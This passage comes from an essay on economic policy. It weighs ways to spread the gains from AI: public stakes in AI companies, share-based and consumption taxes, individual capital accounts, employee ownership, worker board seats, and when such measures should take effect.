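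The offer would also serve OpenAI's interests. It became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, and a government that owns part of OpenAI loses money when it restricts the company's products. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes, which would give his administration revenue and more influence over the companies. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) notes that such stakes would also give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. Sanders's fund would create the same conflict of interest on a larger scale if schools and hospitals came to depend on AI profits.

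Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a slower transfer. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, describes a tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold any, its stake after n years would be:

public share = 1 − 0.975ⁿ

The transfer would reach 22% after ten years and half after about 28. A slow transfer disrupts companies less but gives them more time to lobby for its repeal. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund but leaves open how to pay for it, and describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

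An American fund would pay only Americans, although people everywhere could lose work to American AI. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*). But a country without leading AI companies has no comparable stock to tax and would have to buy shares at market prices.

### Accounts and employee shares

Individual accounts are harder for a later government to take back than a yearly dividend. The US government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic (2026) proposes extending such accounts to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to every working-age adult. Under its proposal, people could spend the money on retraining or moving, and the accounts would hold shares in AI companies as well as index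 funds.

Anthropic acknowledges that accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. A graduate who received $10,000 in 2027 and earned 5% a year above inflation would have about $12,800 in 2032 and $26,500 in 2047. Adding AI shares to the accounts might raise those figures but would also expose people to losses if the companies failed. It would also benefit Anthropic by creating demand for its shares and giving millions of voters a reason to want the share price to rise.

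Britain's experience with savings accounts for children is discouraging. The government gave each child born between 2002 and early 2011 a Child Trust Fund, then ended the program for new children. Hundreds of thousands of those who have turned 18 still haven't claimed their money. Such accounts also do little to spread control of companies, since fund managers usually vote the shares held in index funds.

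Employee ownership can give workers votes as well as income. *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance* (O'Boyle et al., 2016) combined 102 samples and found that firms with employee ownership performed slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.04. So employee ownership doesn't seem to damage companies, though this evidence can't show that it improves them.

Employee ownership excludes people whom firms never hire. Suppose 1,000 employees own 30% of a company through a shared plan. If AI lets the company shrink to 100 people and the plan gives departing employees' shares to those who stay, the same 30% belongs to a tenth as many people. The plan would then make the remaining employees richer, while graduates the company never hired would get nothing.

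### Taxing AI and the people who own it

Most US federal revenue comes from taxes on people's work, so if AI replaced workers, revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider two stages of this problem. In the first, AI replaces human labor but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then rely mainly on consumption taxes, with different rates for different goods. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.

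The design of an AI tax matters as much as its rate. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood distinguish final services, such as an AI tutor for a child, from productive investment, such as AI that designs a better battery. A tax on every use of AI would fall on both. If three firms in a supply chain each paid a 10% tax on their sales, passed it on and added little value, the final price would rise by about 33%. A 10% tax on the final sale alone would raise it by 10%. Taxing only final sales therefore does less to slow useful AI.

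A consumption tax takes little from large fortunes. Under a 20% tax on spending, a family that earns $100 million and spends $20 million pays $4 million, or 4% of its income. A family that earns $50,000 and spends it all pays 20%. The tax could pay for a basic income, but the rich family's wealth and political influence would keep growing.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economic value and also use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing them is like harvesting fish. If the systems control resources worth $100 billion that grow by 10% a year, an annual tax of $10 billion leaves the total unchanged. A smaller tax lets the total grow, so people can take more later. The right rate depends on how much people value present income over future income. Any such tax works only if governments can still enforce it.

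Rich people and companies may move to avoid taxes on capital. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires. It applied to those who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so that they couldn't avoid the tax by leaving later. The California Budget & Policy Center expected opponents to challenge this rule in court. *CA Decides*, from the Hoover Institution, a think tank critical of such taxes, notes that nine European countries have repealed their wealth taxes, partly because they were so expensive to collect.

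Evidence from Scandinavia suggests that few wealthy people move to avoid wealth taxes. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen et al., 2024) estimates that raising the top rate there by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. But moving from California to Texas is easier than leaving Sweden, and companies can move profits without moving people. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from its main rules. A tax on AI services based on where customers live would be harder to avoid, because companies couldn't reduce it by moving data centers abroad.

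### Competition and access to AI

Competition can stop an AI company from charging monopoly prices, and wider access to AI lets more people start businesses. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that access to AI should be as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity. OpenAI sells that access, so it would gain if governments paid for it.

Free access to a technology can fail to create competition. In 1956, the settlement of a US government antitrust case forced AT&T to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this led to lasting growth in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Free patents weren't enough for rivals in telecommunications, because AT&T still dominated that industry. By analogy, free AI models may help people start firms in many fields while doing little to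 weaken companies that own the data centers or already have the customers.

Sanders's bill would force companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them, mainly to give the public a stake in the AI part. Separation wouldn't by itself create new competitors. Even strong competition might only lower prices, which helps people with an income more than people without one.

### Workers' seats on boards

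A German reform allows a clean test of whether board seats help workers. Stock corporations had to reserve a third of the seats on their supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives, for workers' representatives. In August 1994, the reform ended this requirement for new companies but kept it for existing ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded just before and just after the change, and used limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect, as a check.

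Jäger and colleagues found that giving workers a third of board seats had no effect on wages, pay differences within firms, or the share of income that went to workers. It didn't reduce investment either, and a 2019 version of the study found that shared governance, if anything, increased it. The effects were probably small because shareholders hold the other two thirds of the seats and can outvote the workers. The study doesn't show what would happen if workers had half the votes or a veto over automation.

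Board representatives also answer to current employees, who may prefer to protect their own jobs by reducing junior hiring. A formal vote gives workers less power than the ability to stop production. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months, when AI couldn't yet replace them.

Governments can also spread political influence outside the workplace. Seattle sends residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonan (2022) found that the program increased the number of donors by about 350%. But vouchers don't limit what rich opponents can spend, and Seattle residents can't give theirs to campaigns for or against a ballot measure.

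### Acting before bargaining power weakens

Public stakes in AI companies and taxes on capital need political support. People will need these measures most once employers no longer need their work, but by then they may have less leverage to get them passed.

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a 5% tax on billionaires, in November 2026 after its opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1 (LAist, 2026, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*). Silicon Valley billionaires provided much of the money, and with 83% of votes counted, 53.8% were against the tax (Inquisitr, 2026, *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects*). Money may have decided such a close vote, but the state's Democratic governor also opposed the tax and warned that rich residents would leave. In a survey that summer, 69% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to give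 half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*), but that support might not survive a similar campaign.

Democracies have taxed powerful owners before. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) points out that governments responded to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly, by introducing modern income taxes and later expanding estate and wealth taxes. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. On this view, voters can wait to see how AI affects the economy and then tax those who gain the most.

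The history of those taxes makes waiting look riskier. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that democracy alone did little to raise taxes on the rich. The large increases came when governments raised mass armies for the two world wars, and it seemed fair that the rich should pay while ordinary people fought. A government with automated weapons and factories wouldn't need that sacrifice from ordinary people, so this reason for taxing the rich would no longer apply.

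The case against acting early is that nobody knows whether wages will collapse. A badly designed tax could slow medical research or push AI companies abroad to prevent a problem that never arrives. Let p be the chance that AI leaves most people without bargaining power, L the loss from having waited in that case, and C the cost of an unnecessary policy. Acting early is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

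If an unnecessary tax would cost $100 billion and delaying a necessary one would cost $900 billion, acting early makes sense when the probability that the tax will be needed is above 10%. This rule is hard to apply because people disagree about both costs and the probability.

Anthropic proposes tying policy to the unemployment rate, with capital accounts now, wider unemployment insurance at around 10% unemployment, and possibly public wealth funds and taxes on AI once unemployment passes its historical peak. Dario Amodei has also suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains (Fortune, 2026). This schedule avoids taxing AI companies for a disaster that may not happen. But it postpones the taxes until workers would have the least leverage to get them, and the delay benefits Anthropic. Unemployment is also a poor trigger for these policies, because junior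 hiring in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen with little effect on the unemployment rate.

A government could instead pass the tax now and have it start automatically if, say, the labor share fell by five percentage points. Companies would pay nothing unless that happened, and supporters wouldn't need to win another vote to start the tax. A later legislature could still repeal the law before the tax began. A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, but Alaska's protected only the fund, so politicians could still cut the dividend.
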